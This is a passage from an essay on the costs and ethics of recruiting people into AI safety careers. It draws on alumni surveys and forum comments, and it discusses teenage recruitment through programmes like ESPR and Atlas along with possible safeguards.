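Even people who are accepted can struggle. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one respondent had spent years applying for any suitable safety job and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A third left feeling they had no place in the community, and wondered whether this was useful to learn.

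A recruit may also leave valuable work behind. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills and interests. The commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. When such a person moves, the workforce model adds one worker but does not subtract anything for the work they leave.

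Another commenter replied that the field needs many kinds of worker and that two doctors with a background in public health were doing exceptional work on AI risk. They also thought that talented people often stay away because they wrongly believe they aren't good enough. Kairos has tried to word its rejections to steer some people towards other careers without discouraging those who should try again. This is hard to do in a letter to somebody the organisation barely knows.

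Career advice can also go out of date within a single career, as it did when EA's advisers shifted their emphasis from donations to talent gaps. Progress in AI could make today's advice outdated too. A third commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Others replied that much of the useful work is outside research, in policy and in explaining the situation to people. Recruiters can't remove this uncertainty, but they can tell applicants how many people apply, how many find lasting jobs and how quickly the advice might change.

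Teenagers need more protection than that. A few programmes have recruited them directly, including the Atlas Fellowship and ESPR, a summer camp on clear thinking. When Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in or near the field in 2023, seven named ESPR among their four most important influences and six named Atlas. Nanda found LessWrong at 14 through the Harry Potter story and went to ESPR at 17 or 18. He had expected to go into finance, and he now does safety research at Google DeepMind.

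The worry is that a 16-year-old is badly placed to judge an argument that the world may soon end, especially when impressive adults make it and new friends believe it. Generous spending can also be persuasive. Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, recalls that the organisers of a 2022 workshop spent an "absurd" amount on each person, which felt like a sign that it was worth it for him in particular to think about the subject. The spending showed how much the organisers believed in their cause, but not whether they were right. Floyd was an adult by then, and a teenager might find it harder to separate the two.

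Defenders of recruiting teenagers can answer that teenagers choose degrees at 17 anyway, often with worse information, and that armies and banks recruit young people less scrupulously. Most of the field's workers who heard of these ideas early are glad they did, though people who regret it are unlikely to be in the surveys. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* answered the worry that today's teenagers will arrive too late by saying that some high-school students do useful work within a year. If so, they are doing this work while still at school, which makes the ethical question harder.

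A programme for teenagers can lower the risk by teaching mathematics and programming useful in any career, inviting people who think the danger is exaggerated, and keeping parents informed. It should also make sure a student thinking of leaving school or changing degree can talk to an adviser who has no stake in recruiting them.
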